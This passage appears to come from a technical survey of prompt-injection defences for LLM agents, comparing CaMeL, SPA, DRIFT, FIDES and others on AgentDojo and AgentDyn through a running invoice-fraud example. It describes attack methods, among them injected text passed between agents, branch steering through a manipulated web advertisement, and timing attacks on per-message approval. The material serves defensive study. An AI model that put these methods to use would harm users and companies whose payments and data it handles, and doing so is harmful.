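Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into several requests to test this. The fixed plan alone completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. With flow checks, it completed 35.3% of tasks, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Two of the attacks that succeeded with flow checks did so in runs where SPA had rejected the plan, and if this test also used 949 attacks, those two account for the entire 0.2%. Letting the planner read the stored values raised attack success only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but Girrens and Wang consider these attacks a weak test of delayed injections.

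The same problem arises when one agent gives work to another. In every successful attack in the multi-agent tests of CaMeL, the main agent copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions for a second agent, whose planner then treated the text as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a hierarchy of agents with any untrusted tool lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even if each agent has it. Their solution passes untrusted values through a separate channel that the second planner can't read. With this change, no attack succeeded, and completion on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

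### Branches, false content and wrong requests

If a plan has branches, untrusted values can determine which one runs. Suppose a plan pays the account in the register unless the invoice includes a change-of-bank notice, in which case it pays the account on the invoice. A fraudster can't add a step to this plan, but he can direct the payment to his own account by including that notice.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. They manipulated an advertisement on a web page so that an agent followed a legitimate branch of its plan to a site the attacker chose. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first, but neither defence reliably stopped the attacks, and a broader filter would have blocked more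 legitimate actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) argues that such agents need limits on both steps and values, since different branches may require different permissions.

SPA treats conditions more strictly. It would reject the payment in both branches of the invoice plan because the decision to make it depends on the invoice.

A permitted flow can still carry false content, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If a fraudster persuades an employee to change the supplier's account in the register to X-9034, that account has a trusted origin, and a policy that requires accounts to come from the register will accept it.

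Finally, these designs treat the user's request as trusted. If the clerk types 1034 instead of 1043, the agent pays the wrong invoice. If he copies part of a fraudster's email into the request, the planner treats it as part of his instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the user's text from the model's context once the model has turned it into a query. The text then can't influence later steps, but it can still influence the query. If the clerk himself wants to defraud the company, a system that carries out his request will help him.

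### How much work can be planned in advance

Li and colleagues argue that the benchmarks make agents with fixed plans look better than they are. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. They built AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life that all require such changes. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice to log in before checkout. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the share of attacks that succeeded.

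| Model | No defence | CaMeL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.8% | 0% / 0% | 30.0% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% / 20.6% | 0% / 0% | 36.7% / 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% / 11.9% | 0% / 0% | 33.3% / 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% / 11.9% | 0% / 0% | 11.7% / 5.9% |

DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it during the run. It kept more than half of the completed tasks with each model and blocked most attacks.

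CaMeL's scores are zero largely because every task chosen needs a step that the agent discovers only along the way. The scores show that a fixed program can't do such tasks, but they don't measure how much of a company's work is like this. The models tested are also old, and Li and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models.

Flow checks and fixed plans can each reduce an agent's performance. SPA's 24-point loss on AgentDojo came from the flow checks, since almost every task there can be planned in advance. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn came from the fixed plan. A company whose invoices all follow the same procedure would avoid most of the performance loss from a fixed plan, but it would still have to decide which values from an invoice may reach `pay`.

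Planners may be able to anticipate more than Li and colleagues' results suggest. Foerster and colleagues had planners write programs for computer use with a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average computer-use plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

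The paper reports that this design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures depend on repeated attempts. The first appears to count the best of five attempts, in which the agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With one attempt, it solved 31. The second compares the best of three attempts with what seems to be a single attempt by the undefended model. With one attempt, the protected small model solved 51 of 339 tasks, while the undefended one solved about 60. Relying on several attempts also requires someone to recognize the successful one, and if the task involves payments, a failed attempt may already have moved money.

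**Restricted replanning.** An agent can also plan one step at a time if the planner never sees the content of the results. FIDES works this way. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, it solved about as many tasks in five attempts as CaMeL did, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.9 times as many. Neither system can complete a task whose steps are written in an untrusted document, because both prevent the agent from following such a document.

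Other designs relax the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) keeps the step-by-step agent but compares each action with a set that a separate planner derived from the user's request and the tool descriptions. An exact match passes, but the planner can't list the exact payment for invoice 1043 because it doesn't have the account or amount, so a less exact check has to decide such cases. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the agent receives the approved plan as guidance and may depart from it when something unexpected happens. This helps the agent finish tasks, but nothing enforces the plan.

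Flexibility is risky because the tasks that need it most may also be the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested attacks on all three of AgentDyn's task sets. In the shopping and software sets, at most 25.4% of attacks succeeded when the user's request fully specified the task, compared with up to 77.8% when it left the actions open. The daily-life set showed no such pattern.

**Approval by a person.** Li and colleagues told their agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise often stopped to ask. This made the defences comparable, but it ruled out asking the user about unexpected steps, which is an obvious solution. Foerster and colleagues note that a person can inspect a complete plan before it runs. But in the invoice plan, the clerk would see only the reference `$s1.account`, so he could object to taking the account number from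 an invoice but couldn't notice that the number is wrong.

The clerk's approval therefore has to cover the finished call and its exact arguments. Dongol shows why with an agent that needs approval for each message it sends. If an approval covers any one message, an injected message containing private data can use that approval before the planned message is sent. If it covers only the exact text, the injected message gets through only when it matches that text. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

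Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and even an attentive user can miss data hidden in an ordinary-looking email. An account number is easier to check, but the clerk has to check it against a source the fraudster doesn't control. X-9034 matches the invoice, so to catch the fraud he would have to call the supplier, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.
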